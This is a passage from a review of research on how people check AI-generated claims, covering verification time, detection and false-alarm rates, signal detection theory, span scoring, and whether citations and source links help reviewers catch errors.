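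The times from Irons and colleagues have this weakness because all of them, including the 33.0 seconds for the group with retrieved passages, cover only correct verdicts. The explanation group accepted more than half of the wrong answers, and its average excludes the time spent on those. That average could be too high or too low, depending on whether people accepted the wrong answers quickly or slowly.

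Zhang and colleagues checked whether timing only correct trials biased their estimate of the time saved by HANSEL, a tool that reopens the web pages an agent relied on and highlights the relevant parts. In correct trials, the 14 participants averaged 130.4 seconds with HANSEL and 167.7 seconds with an ordinary interface that listed source links. The saving was 43 seconds after adjusting for differences between tasks and people, and 45 seconds when the researchers included all 112 trials. Accuracy was similar in the two conditions, at 82.1% and 75.0%, so excluding incorrect trials was unlikely to cause much bias.

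### Errors caught per hour

Time and detection can be combined into one figure:

errors caught per hour = (3,600 ÷ seconds per claim) × base rate × detection rate

Here is an invented comparison in which 10% of the claims are wrong:

| | Slower condition | Faster condition |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds per claim | 60 | 40 |
| Claims checked per hour | 60 | 90 |
| Wrong claims among them | 6 | 9 |
| Detection rate | 70% | 40% |
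| Errors caught per hour | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Errors missed per hour | 1.8 | 5.4 |

In the same amount of time, the faster reviewers check 50% more claims but catch fewer errors. They spend two thirds as long on each claim, so to catch as many errors they would need a detection rate of at least two thirds of the slower reviewers' rate, or about 47%.

By the same calculation, a slower aid can catch more errors per hour. In *eTracer* (2026), 30 people decided which sentences of an AI answer they could safely cite. When the interface highlighted contradicting evidence as well as supporting evidence, they rejected 51.9% of the sentences that had evidence against them, up from 23.4%. Detection rose by a factor of 2.2 while the time taken rose only modestly, so they caught more errors per hour.

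Errors caught per hour can still make a poor aid look acceptable. The averages from Irons and colleagues work out to about 17 errors caught per hour, both for reviewers with the full article and for those with AI explanations. But the reviewers with explanations would check nearly twice as many answers and accept about 25 wrong ones per hour, compared with about 6 for those with the full article. These estimates are rough because the times exclude answers that reviewers misjudged.

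The most useful measure depends on the task. If someone must check every claim in a report before publication, the detection rate determines how many errors reach readers, and verification time determines how much labor is needed. Errors caught per hour is more useful when there is too much text to check in full. *U-Lens* (2026) tested a situation like this with 18 people, who had a limited number of checks and had to choose which statements to use them on.

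### The clarifying-questions experiment

Zheng and colleagues found that people spent less time reviewing an AI answer if the assistant had first asked them about their preferences. The 180 participants each worked through three everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment or arranging a group dinner. Half of them answered two clarifying questions before each recommendation.

Each decision came with three strict requirements, and two of the three answers a participant saw broke one of them. For example, a participant needed a smart lock installed within a week. The assistant asked whether they wanted to install it themselves, then recommended a lock that suited their preference but would take two weeks to arrive. Participants could spot the problem by comparing the answer with the list of requirements, without opening a source. The researchers chose this kind of error after a pilot with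 21 people, in which six found a broken requirement and only one found a factual error.

| Outcome | With questions | Without questions | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean review time | 55.0 s | 80.7 s | Yes |
| Mean evaluation time | 60.4 s | 81.0 s | Yes |
| Answers for which participants opened a source | 37% | 46% | No |
| Flawed answers in which they named the broken requirement | 30% | 38% | No |
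| Flawed answers accepted unchanged | 52% | 39% | Yes |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 76% | 61% | Yes |

Based on the raw means, review with questions took 0.68 times as long as review without them. In the researchers' model, which used log times, the ratio was 0.77. Some very long reviews in the group without questions probably explain the difference between the two ratios, since times in that group varied about twice as much as in the other.

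Shorter review could mean less scrutiny. People who had answered questions reported less need to double-check and accepted more flawed answers. They named 23% of the errors in the parts of an answer that the questions had covered, compared with 37% in the part that the questions had not covered. Review time was about the same wherever the error was, so it did not reflect this difference.

But some of the time saved may be harmless. Participants had already thought about two of the three choices, which would make the answer quicker to read. The answers also fitted their preferences better, and they asked for fewer changes over matters of taste, which would help explain why they accepted more correct answers too. The difference in how often the two groups named errors could be due to chance, so the experiment shows that people spent less time reviewing and accepted more answers, but not how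 much, if at all, their detection of errors declined.

Neither clock included the time spent answering the questions, so the whole exchange was not necessarily shorter. The review clock also excluded any reading participants did while the answer was still appearing on the screen and any checking they did later on the evaluation page.

### Reading time

AI-written text might take longer to check because it takes longer to read. In *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing*, Cekini, Biondi and colleagues (2026) compared 496 news articles by human journalists with rewrites by GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model. They trained a model on eye-tracking recordings from earlier studies and used it to predict how long people would look at each word, but they did not time anyone reading these texts.

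The predicted total time was 115.6 seconds for the AI versions and 117.1 for the originals. The AI versions were about 3% shorter, but their words were longer and rarer, and the predicted time per word was 233.4 milliseconds, compared with 229.9 for the originals. Both differences are statistically significant but too small to matter to most reviewers. They also depend on the model being equally accurate for both kinds of text. On human-written test passages, its predictions were off by about 15 milliseconds per word on average, over four times the 3.5-millisecond difference between the versions. Random errors of that size largely cancel out over 496 pairs, but a consistent error on AI-written text would not.

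Even an exact reading time for an answer would cover only a small part of the time needed to verify it. One of the longer answers in the experiment by Irons and colleagues, on the effects of feeding predators, has 22 words and takes about five seconds to read at 233 milliseconds per word. Reviewers with the full article averaged 45.8 seconds per correct verdict, so most of their time must have gone into finding the evidence, reading it and deciding.

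### Separating reading from searching

The total time a reviewer spends on a page does not show how much went to each activity. In *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), people spent longer on a search task when the AI's answer included reference links. They may have spent the extra time reading the sources, or just looking at a longer page.

Click logs give more detail. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) recorded how often users hovered over or clicked on references in several chatbots. Both rates were below 25% on every system, and for ChatGPT they were about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Counting all the time on these pages as verification would therefore include many people who never looked at a source. In *Seeing to Think?* (2026), the software logged reading separately from exploring citations, writing and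 prompting the AI. The essay task took a median of almost 23 minutes, and average reading time ranged from 23 to 69 seconds depending on how the page displayed its sources. The standard deviations were about twice the averages or more, so a few people did much of the reading.

Screen recordings can show the order of the steps. Zhang and colleagues coded theirs by what the participant was using at each moment, such as the agent's answer, its activity log or an outside browser. Moves between the answer and the browser made up 39.0% of all moves with the ordinary interface and 9.6% with HANSEL. This helps explain the time saved, although the percentages are shares of moves, not of time. *Attribution Gradients* (2025) gives times for one participant, who spent 6.5 minutes of a ten-minute task reading the results section of a single paper.

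Eye tracking can show where people look when they aren't clicking. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) found that users pay more attention to the early part of an AI answer than to the rest, which suggests that errors near the end may get less scrutiny. *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025) divided the screen into a label, the text and a rating scale, and found that people looked longer at AI-written text. Those three areas cover reading and rating, but not the search for evidence. Researchers could measure that too by putting the source in its own area of the screen and separately reporting the seconds spent on the answer, the source and the verdict form.

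## How is the detection of unsupported claims scored?

To score detection, researchers compare each verdict with the reference label and count the four possible combinations. Suppose a reviewer judges 20 claims, six of them unsupported:

| | Reviewer flags the claim | Reviewer accepts the claim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim is unsupported | 4 (hits) | 2 (misses) | 6 |
| Claim is supported | 3 (false alarms) | 11 (correct acceptances) | 14 |
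| Total | 7 | 13 | 20 |

The usual measures all come from this table, but they divide by different totals:

| Measure | Meaning | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | Share of unsupported claims that the reviewer flags | 4 ÷ 6 = 67% |
| False-alarm rate | Share of supported claims that the reviewer flags | 3 ÷ 14 = 21% |
| Precision | Share of flags that are right | 4 ÷ 7 = 57% |
| Acceptance rate | Share of all claims that the reviewer accepts | 13 ÷ 20 = 65% |
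| Overall accuracy | Share of all verdicts that are right | 15 ÷ 20 = 75% |

Computer scientists call the detection rate "recall", psychologists call it the "hit rate" and medical researchers call it "sensitivity". Medical papers also report "specificity", which is 100% minus the false-alarm rate, and call precision the "positive predictive value".

An acceptance rate close to the true share of supported claims doesn't show that a reviewer can tell which claims are supported, because someone who accepted 70% of these claims at random would match that share exactly. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) recommends measuring false alarms as well as hits by placing true but surprising statements beside the errors, so that people who flag whatever looks odd raise false alarms.

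### The CSIRO experiment

The experiment by Irons and colleagues is a useful worked example because its published averages are enough to reconstruct this table for each group. A language model, GPT-OSS:20B, wrote the 15 answers by filling in five fields for each of three general-interest articles about threatened animals: the location of the study, the digital technology used, the threats to the animal, the main finding and the recommended actions. On average, 30% of the answers that participants saw were wrong. For one article, the wrong answers placed a Scottish study in Alberta and listed drones instead of motion-activated cameras.

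The 162 participants were US residents recruited online, and the task took them about 17 minutes. The full-article group could scroll through and search a PDF. The passages group saw three paragraphs selected by BM25, a standard search method that ranks text by the words it shares with a query. The query was the field plus the AI's answer, so a wrong answer brought up paragraphs that resembled it.

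The researchers told the explanation group that "a different AI" had checked the answer, but the same model wrote both the answer and the explanation. They had asked the model to justify every answer, right or wrong. For some wrong answers, the model instead explained why the answer was wrong, and the researchers kept those explanations. Only the full-article group could open the article.

| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
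|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct verdict | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Overall accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Acceptance rate | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Trust in the AI that wrote the answers (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| Workload (0 to 20) | 11.6 | 9.7 | 9.5 |

The differences in time and acceptance were statistically significant between every pair of groups, but the differences in accuracy and confidence were not. The explanation group trusted the answering AI more than the other groups did, but it didn't trust the explanations any more than the others trusted the article or the passages. People who trusted the AI more also accepted more of its answers (correlation 0.57). The researchers suggest this could be circular, with people concluding that the AI was accurate because they had accepted its answers, and then checking it less.

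### Detection rates from the published averages

If 30% of the answers are wrong, D is the detection rate and F is the false-alarm rate, then:

accuracy = 0.7 × (1 − F) + 0.3 × D

acceptance = 0.7 × (1 − F) + 0.3 × (1 − D)

Subtracting the second line from the first removes F and gives D = 0.5 + (accuracy − acceptance) ÷ 0.6. For the full-article group, D is 0.5 + (0.857 − 0.715) ÷ 0.6, or about 74%. Putting this value into the first line gives a false-alarm rate of about 9%.

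| Calculated from group averages | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| False-alarm rate | 9% | 16% | 2% |
| Precision | 78% | 69% | 90% |
| Share of accepted answers that are wrong | 11% | 9% | 21% |

The explanation group had the best precision and by far the worst detection. Its members were usually right when they rejected an answer, but about one in five answers they accepted was wrong.

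These figures are calculated from group averages, not published, but they fit what the paper reports about wrong answers. Irons and colleagues plot accuracy on wrong answers separately and report that the explanation group scored 1.18 standard deviations below the full-article group and 1.78 below the passages group (which the paper's text mislabels). The calculated gaps of 33 and 40 percentage points match these if the standard deviation between people was about 28 points in the first comparison and 23 in the second. That is plausible, because each person saw only four or five wrong answers, and chance alone would produce a spread of about 21 points. With so much variation, the passages group's seven-point lead over the full-article group could easily be due to chance.

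### Simple and synthesised answers

Irons and colleagues also split the answers by type. Location and technology were "simple" fields with short, single answers. Threats, main finding and recommended actions were "synthesised" fields, which needed a list or a summary.

On simple answers, the three groups were about equally accurate. On synthesised answers, the full-article group was significantly more accurate than the explanation group. It was also more accurate than the passages group, but that difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The groups differed more in how many synthesised answers they accepted. The explanation group accepted far more than either of the others, and the passages group accepted the fewest.

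Three paragraphs may not contain everything needed to check a summary of a whole article, and the researchers speculate that people rejected answers they couldn't fully confirm. If so, some of the passages group's detections came from a tendency to reject answers, which would also explain its higher false-alarm rate. The researchers had not planned the split in advance, so it needs a separate test.

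The participants were members of the public with no stake in the data, and the researchers think professional curators might be less inclined to accept the explanations. Each person had only one kind of aid, whereas a real tool might offer a passage, an explanation and the article together. The explanations also recommended a verdict, and ones that gave the case for and against an answer might cause less over-reliance, though other experiments have also found that people accept false claims when an AI explanation supports them. The study used only three articles and 15 fields, so the size of the differences could change with other material.

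### Signal detection theory

The explanation group flagged far fewer answers, both right and wrong. It might have been worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, or just less willing to flag anything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, measures that ability and that willingness separately. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) propose it in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* as a framework for studying how people detect errors in AI output.

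Signal detection theory assumes that each claim gives the reviewer a weak or strong impression of being wrong. Unsupported claims give stronger impressions on average, but the two groups overlap. For example, a supported claim that paraphrases its source loosely may look more doubtful than an unsupported one that borrows the source's wording. The reviewer flags a claim when the impression passes a threshold, called the criterion. In the simplest version, the strengths of the impressions follow two equally wide bell curves, one for supported claims and one for unsupported claims.

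Two numbers then describe the reviewer:

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −0.5 × [z(detection rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half the area under the curve lies to the left of the middle, so z(50%) is 0. About 84% lies to the left of the point one standard deviation above the middle, so z(84%) is about 1 and, by symmetry, z(16%) is about −1. Excel calculates z with NORM.S.INV.

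Sensitivity (d′, pronounced "d-prime") is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. A reviewer with a d′ of 0 can't tell supported from unsupported claims. A reviewer with a d′ of 2 who favours neither verdict has a detection rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16%.

The number c is the position of the criterion relative to the point where the curves cross. It is positive when the reviewer leans towards accepting claims and negative when the reviewer flags them readily. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, note that some authors omit the minus sign, which reverses the meaning. The word "lenient" is also used inconsistently. Peh and colleagues describe over-reliance as a criterion that is too lenient towards the AI, but psychologists usually call a criterion lenient or liberal when it leads to many flags.

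*Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) illustrates the separation with two people who try to tell old faces, which they have seen before, from new ones. The first correctly recognises 84% of the old faces and wrongly calls 16% of the new ones old. For the second, the rates are 98% and 50%. On a test with equal numbers of old and new faces, their accuracy is 84% and 74%, yet both have a d′ of about 2. By this measure their memories are equally good, and the second person is more willing to call a face old.

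The distinction between sensitivity and criterion affects the choice of remedy. Factory inspectors often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, the usual cause is a change in criterion, so remedies for declining sensitivity would fail. Training can also lead people to flag more items without making them better at telling which ones are faulty. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) describes a course on spotting AI-generated images that showed analysts 50 AI images and only seven real ones, which could have taught them to call everything AI-generated. After the course, d′ rose significantly, by 0.36, while c moved by a non-significant 0.12 towards calling images AI-generated.

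### Sensitivity and criterion in the CSIRO experiment

The calculated detection and false-alarm rates from the experiment by Irons and colleagues give these values:

| Calculated from group averages | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.97 | 1.87 | 1.83 |
| Criterion, c | 0.35 | 0.07 | 1.15 |

On this reading, the three groups could tell right answers from wrong ones about equally well, and the explanation group missed more errors because its members were more reluctant to flag answers.

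The value of c doesn't show why reviewers are reluctant to reject answers. An explanation that makes every answer look better supported has the same effect on both rates as a reviewer demanding more evidence before rejecting an answer. People who simply followed the explanations would also produce a similar pattern. They would catch only the wrong answers that the model's explanations did not support, and they would almost never reject a correct one. Telling them to be more suspicious would mainly add false alarms, because nothing on their screen would distinguish a wrong answer with a good defense from a correct one.

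The explanation group's d′ is also imprecise because it depends on about 11 false alarms among roughly 570 verdicts on correct answers. Four fewer false alarms would raise d′ to 2.0, and four more would lower it to 1.7.

Averaging rates across reviewers who differ widely in how readily they flag claims makes the group look less sensitive than its members are. Suppose two reviewers both have a d′ of 2, but one has a c of 0 and the other a c of 1. Their detection rates are 84% and 50%, and their false-alarm rates are 16% and 2%. The averages are 67% and 9%, which give a d′ of only 1.78. Stanislaw and Todorov therefore advise pooling data only from people with similar sensitivity and criteria.

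### Calculating d′ for individual reviewers

Researchers can avoid the averaging problem by calculating d′ for each person, but a reviewer who sees only a few errors often catches all of them or none, and the z of 100% or 0% is infinite. The most common remedy adjusts only these extreme rates, but according to Stanislaw and Todorov, an alternative called the log-linear correction may work better. It adds 0.5 to the number of flags and 1 to the number of claims before dividing. Its advocates apply it to every reviewer, even those without extreme rates. A reviewer who catches five errors out of five and raises no false alarms on ten supported claims gets a hit rate of 5.5 ÷ 6 = 92% and a false-alarm rate of 0.5 ÷ 11 = 4.5%, which give a d′ of about 3.1.

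With only five errors per person, the correction itself has a large influence on the result. A mixed-effects model handles sparse data better because it estimates everyone's values together. The version for signal detection predicts whether a reviewer flags a claim:

z(chance of flagging) = −c + d′ × (½ if the claim is unsupported, −½ if it is supported)

The researchers then let c and d′ vary between reviewers and conditions. This separates an aid's effect on how readily people flag any claim (c) from its effect on how well they tell supported claims from unsupported ones (d′).

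The assumption that the curves are equally wide may also be wrong. If it is, d′ changes whenever the criterion does, so two groups with very different criteria may not be comparable. Researchers can't test the assumption with a single yes-or-no verdict per claim, but they can with confidence ratings. They combine the verdict and the rating into one scale, from "certainly supported" to "certainly unsupported", and calculate the detection and false-alarm rates at every possible cut-off. Plotting these rates against each other gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. If the bell curves are equally wide, plotting the z values of the rates instead gives a straight line with a slope of 1.

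The area under the ROC curve also measures sensitivity, and it doesn't depend on where a reviewer sets the criterion. It equals the chance that the reviewer would pick out the unsupported claim from a pair in which the other claim is supported. Guessing gives an area of 50%, and a d′ of 2 corresponds to about 92%.

### How the base rate changes the meaning of a flag

Detection and false-alarm rates each describe one kind of claim, so the mix of claims doesn't enter into them. Precision depends heavily on the mix:

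precision = (base rate × D) ÷ [base rate × D + (1 − base rate) × F]

The table applies the full-article group's rates, 74% and 9%, to 1,000 claims. The 11% row uses the base rate that Xu and colleagues measured in Google's AI summaries.

| Base rate | Errors caught | False alarms | Precision | Overall accuracy | Accuracy of accepting everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 222 | 63 | 78% | 86% | 70% |
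| 11% | 81 | 80 | 50% | 89% | 89% |
| 5% | 37 | 86 | 30% | 90% | 95% |
| 1% | 7 | 89 | 8% | 91% | 99% |

The same reviewer's flags are right about 78% of the time when 30% of claims are wrong, and about 30% of the time when 5% are. When 11% are wrong, careful checking gives the same overall accuracy as accepting every claim unread, even though the reviewer catches 81 of the 110 errors in 1,000 claims. When 5% are wrong, accepting every claim unread gives higher accuracy than checking. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of checking when errors are infrequent.

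The arithmetic assumes that reviewers behave the same way at every base rate, although people may miss more errors when errors are rare.

*Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* illustrates the difference between test material and ordinary work. The study first tested AI models and human readers on reports with 127 deliberately inserted errors, a higher density than in practice. The researchers then ran the system on 800 consecutive real reports, which contained 117 errors, or 14.6 per 100 reports. Only 56.5% of the system's flags on these reports were correct. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much effort it takes to dismiss a false alarm, and the researchers argue that a brief look is often enough.

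### The best criterion

A reviewer with a given d′ can catch more errors only by raising more false alarms, so somebody has to decide how many false alarms an extra catch is worth. Peh and colleagues give the standard formula for the threshold with the highest expected value:

β = (share of supported claims ÷ share of unsupported claims) × (stake on a supported claim ÷ stake on an unsupported claim)

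The stake on a supported claim is how much better it is to accept the claim than to flag it, and the stake on an unsupported claim is how much better it is to flag the claim than to accept it. β is the height of the unsupported curve divided by the height of the supported curve, both measured at the criterion. Dividing the natural logarithm of β by d′ gives c.

Take a reviewer with a d′ of 2:

| Base rate | Cost of a miss compared with a false alarm | Best c | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
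|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Equal | 0.42 | 72% | 8% |
| 30% | 5 times as high | −0.38 | 92% | 27% |
| 5% | Equal | 1.47 | 32% | 1% |
| 5% | 19 times as high | 0 | 84% | 16% |

If a missed error is as bad as a false alarm, the full-article group's c of 0.35 was close to the best value, while the passages group flagged claims too readily and the explanation group not readily enough. If a missed error is five times as bad as a false alarm, all three groups flagged too few claims.

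In the third row, where 5% of claims are wrong and missing an error counts the same as flagging a correct claim, the best policy misses about two thirds of the errors. An organisation that pays reviewers for overall accuracy on mostly correct text therefore gives them an incentive to let most errors through.

A second look can reduce the false alarms that come with a low threshold. Stanislaw and Todorov describe how radiologists who had disagreed about the same X-rays learned to go through all the images and flag readily, then re-examine the flagged ones with a stricter criterion. Reviewers of AI text could do the same, though the second pass can't recover errors that the first one missed.

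### Scoring individual claims

When reviewers judge claims one at a time, every claim fits into one cell of the two-by-two table, as long as the study has rules for ambiguous responses. Wen and colleagues let their programming evaluators answer "unsure". Counting such answers as acceptances lowers the detection rate, and counting them as flags raises the false-alarm rate, so reporting them separately is clearest.

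Reviewers can also flag a wrong claim for the wrong reason. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, participants who had not answered clarifying questions asked for changes to 61% of the flawed answers but named the broken requirement in only 38%. Either figure could be used as a detection rate, and the choice should depend on whether a vague objection would lead someone to fix the error.

### Scoring marked spans

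Some studies ask people to highlight the wrong words, or spans, in a text. Researchers then need a rule for scoring partial matches. For example, an answer might read "The company bought two startups in 2020 as part of its expansion into healthcare" when the source contains nothing about the last seven words, and a reviewer might highlight only "expansion into healthcare".

| What the reviewer marks | Exact match | Any overlap | Precision by word | Detection by word |
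|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole sentence | Miss | Hit | 50% | 100% |
| Only "healthcare" | Miss | Hit | 100% | 14% |

Counting any overlap as a hit favours people who highlight whole paragraphs, and exact matching penalises small differences that don't matter to a reader. *SHAM-Bench* (2026), a test for automated detectors, shows how much can depend on the matching rule. One detector's marks overlapped with 7,542 of 10,066 reference spans (74.9%). Marks that were too long had an average of 23 extra words, and those that were too short missed an average of 31. Many of the detector's apparent failures were therefore disagreements about where an error begins and ends. A language model attributed 64% of the spans the detector missed entirely to mistakes in the human labels.

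Unmarked text has no natural number of "correct acceptances", because it doesn't divide into a fixed number of possible spans. Without that count there is no false-alarm rate and no d′, unless the researchers score every word or sentence separately. Studies of spans usually report precision and recall instead, often combined as the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is 1 when the marks match the reference perfectly, but it can be very low even between people. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), two groups of annotators marked errors in the same summaries, and the F1 score never exceeded 0.34 with either group as the reference. A new reviewer who scored 0.34 on that material would therefore be doing about as well as the human annotators, though the same score would be poor against a dependable reference.

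### Scoring whole documents

A verdict on a whole document doesn't show how many errors the reviewer found. If a reviewer has a 40% chance of catching each error and rejects a document after finding one, a document with three errors has a 78% chance of rejection. Similarly, with a 9% false-alarm rate per claim, a faultless document of 20 claims has an 85% chance of at least one wrong flag. Verdicts are rarely independent, as both calculations assume, but theTwo examples show why a detection rate for documents can't be used as a detection rate for claims. Belikova and Rykov make a similar point about software, where methods called "hallucination detection" often solve different problems because some judge whole responses and others judge claims or spans.

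Researchers can also plant errors in a whole document and count how many the reviewer reports. This gives a detection rate, but false alarms are harder to count because somebody has to assess every other complaint. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* reports that the best AI system caught 71 of 100 errors planted in ten papers, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. Combining several reviewers' flags can never lower the detection rate, but it also collects all their false alarms, which the study did not count.

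The seven errors that no system caught were all omissions, where the researchers had deleted information from a paper. Omissions are hard to score because reviewers have no claim to flag or phrase to highlight. Researchers who include them have to let reviewers describe what is missing, and have to decide in advance which descriptions count as correct.

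## Do citations and source links help more than plain text?

Citations and links often make checking faster, but they usually don't help people catch more errors. In most tests of links to the exact passage or table cell behind a claim, people checked faster but caught about as many errors as they did without the links, or fewer. In one large experiment with ordinary links to web pages, people accepted fewer wrong answers but took longer. Other studies of citations measured only how much people trusted an answer or how easy it felt to check, and trust can rise without anyone opening a source.

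Links save time when they replace a search. A reviewer checking a summary against a long source document has to find the relevant passage for every claim, and look through the whole document before concluding that a claim isn't there. With a link to the passage, the reviewer only has to compare it with the claim. A link to the whole document saves much less time, and a link to the wrong passage can waste time or lead the reviewer to reject a claim that the document supports elsewhere.

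Links can also influence people who never open them. Citations make an answer look well researched, and a reader may assume that somebody has already checked it. To separate this effect from any real help with checking, a study has to measure verification time and detection of unsupported claims as well as trust, and preferably record who opened the sources.

### Links to table cells

In *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references*, Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023) ran an early test with SymGen, a system that links values in a text to the table cells they came from. The language model receives a table and writes a text with placeholders for the values. For example, it writes the name of the field that holds the visiting team's city instead of "Portland". Software then replaces each placeholder with the value from that field. Readers can hover over a value to see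 the field's name and highlight its cell in the table.

Copying stops the model from misquoting a cell, but the model can still copy the wrong cell or make a false claim about a correct number. For example, it could give a player's correct score but wrongly call it the highest in the game.

Links like these are hard to add after the text is written. The researchers also tried adding them by searching the table for each value in the text. In 20 basketball summaries, this found the right field only 35% or 46% of the time, depending on the model that wrote the text. A game's table has hundreds of fields, and many hold the same number. SymGen's own references were right more than 99% of the time.

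For the human test, the researchers recruited 60 people online to judge whether basketball summaries agreed with a table of statistics, which was shown beside every summary. Each person judged four summaries, two with SymGen's links and two without, and each summary had a 50% chance of containing an error. The researchers created each error by replacing one reference with another whose value differed by no more than two units. In a practice example, the text gave Stephen Curry 38 points instead of 37, and hovering over the 38 showed that it was his team's three-point shooting percentage.

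| | Plain text | Text with SymGen links |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time to a verdict | 2.50 minutes | 1.98 minutes |
| Error detection | No difference found | No difference found |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 4.44 | 4.63 |
| Ease of deciding (1 to 5) | 3.63 | 4.14 |

The links cut checking time by 21%. Surprisingly, they didn't also improve detection, even though the mismatched label revealed the error to anyone who hovered over the affected number. But the study was too small to rule out an improvement. Sixty people judged four summaries each, which gave only about 60 verdicts on faulty summaries per version, so the study could easily have missed a difference of 15 percentage points. It also tested only wrong values, not false statements around correct ones.

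### Links to passages

Most AI answers draw on prose, where a citation can point to anything from a whole document to a few words. In *Attribute First, then Generate*, Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) made citations shorter by having the model choose its sources before writing. The model first picks out relevant passages, then groups them by planned sentence, then writes each sentence from its own group. Those passages become the sentence's citation. The researchers call the result "locally attributable" text and compared it with the output of an existing method that cites whole documents.

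| | Whole-document citations | Passage citations |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: cited text per sentence | 844 tokens | 75 tokens |
| Summaries: time to check support | 47 seconds | 22 seconds |
| Summaries: sentences fully supported by their citations | 89.3% | 79.9% |
| Answers to questions: cited text per sentence | 2,153 tokens | 48 tokens |
| Answers to questions: time to check support | 59 seconds | 35 seconds |
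| Answers to questions: sentences fully supported by their citations | 87.6% | 94.4% |

Passage citations reduced checking time by 53% for summaries and 41% for answers. They reduced the amount of cited text by much more, so reading that text is evidently only part of checking.

These savings don't show how passage citations compare with plain text, because both versions had citations. The two methods also produced different texts, so the wording could explain some of the difference. The annotators judged only whether the citation supported the sentence, not whether the source did. The passages didn't fully support 109 sentences, but about 42% of these had partial support, and the missing details were often in the same or a neighbouring sentence of the source. A reader who looked there would take longer than the annotators did. The researchers didn't measure how many errors the annotators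 caught.

Later experiments at this level of detail, by Zhang and colleagues and by Irons and colleagues, also measured accuracy. Highlighted web pages and retrieved passages saved time, with no clear difference in accuracy.

*HoT* (2025) reports a less favourable result for highlights that link a model's reasoning to facts in the question. In its experiment, 63 students each judged ten answers to arithmetic and reading-comprehension problems. They averaged 47.3 seconds with highlights and 62.4 seconds without, a 24% reduction. With highlights, they recognised more of the correct answers but caught only 54.8% of the wrong ones, fewer than without, because the highlights made them more likely to accept any answer. *HoT* notes that highlights can still raise overall accuracy because models are usually right, but overall accuracy doesn't show how many errors were missed.

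Highlighting only the evidence that supports an answer may make people more likely to accept it. In the *eTracer* experiment, people rejected far more of the doubtful sentences when the interface also highlighted evidence against them.

### Links to web pages

Most chatbots and AI search engines cite web pages. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people think aloud while answering questions with ChatGPT. One question asked how many grains of rice would be on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on every square. ChatGPT assumed the wrong board size. One participant at first accepted its answer, then checked the sources and noticed the mistake.

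The researchers then ran a preregistered experiment with 308 US adults. Each person answered eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, with help from a fictional AI system called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, half came with three web links, and half came with an explanation, meaning a paragraph of supporting detail. Every participant saw all eight combinations of correctness, links and explanation, with the questions assigned at random. Participants could open the links but were asked not to search the web themselves.

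| | Answer alone | Answer and links | Answer and explanation | Answer, explanation and links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 78.2% | 68.2% | 82.8% | 76.9% |
| Correct answers accepted | 67.2% | 73.4% | 78.2% | 79.9% |
| Mean time, wrong answers | 53 s | 83 s | 63 s | 86 s |
| Mean time, correct answers | 63 s | 74 s | 65 s | 78 s |
| Confidence after wrong answers (1 to 7) | 4.92 | 5.43 | 5.47 | 5.61 |

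Chatbots normally explain their answers, so the last two columns come closest to comparing plain model text with cited text. Adding links to explained answers reduced acceptance of wrong answers from 82.8% to 76.9%. For answers without an explanation, adding links reduced it from 78.2% to 68.2%. The times include both checking and rating each answer.

Explanations made people more likely to accept both correct and wrong answers. In signal detection terms, this is mainly a shift in the criterion, or how readily people accept an answer. Links made people more likely to accept correct answers and less likely to accept wrong ones, so they became better at telling them apart. A likely reason is that a source gives people something to compare with the answer, while an explanation only gives reasons to accept it. An AI assistant that supplies evidence without a verdict also gives people something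 to compare.

Even with links, people accepted most of the wrong answers. This is partly because the researchers chose questions that fewer than half of pilot participants could answer correctly. Without links or explanations, participants accepted wrong answers more often than correct ones. Links might make more or less difference on questions where people have better intuitions.

The links were also better than many that people see in practice. The researchers took them from the search engine Perplexity and found that all the pages were real, relevant and generally accurate. Links to pages that don't support the answer would probably help less.

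Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source link, and 45 opened at least one every time they had the chance. When people opened a link, they caught 37.0% of wrong answers, compared with 24.2% when they had links but didn't open any. They also took about twice as long, averaging 2.11 minutes instead of 1.08. Because people chose whether to click, some of the difference in detection may reflect more careful people or easier questions.

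Readers could have spotted some wrong answers without a source, because 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. The researchers hadn't planted the contradictions, so other differences between the questions could explain part of this gap.

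### Which designs improve speed or accuracy

| Design | Compared with | Checking time | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
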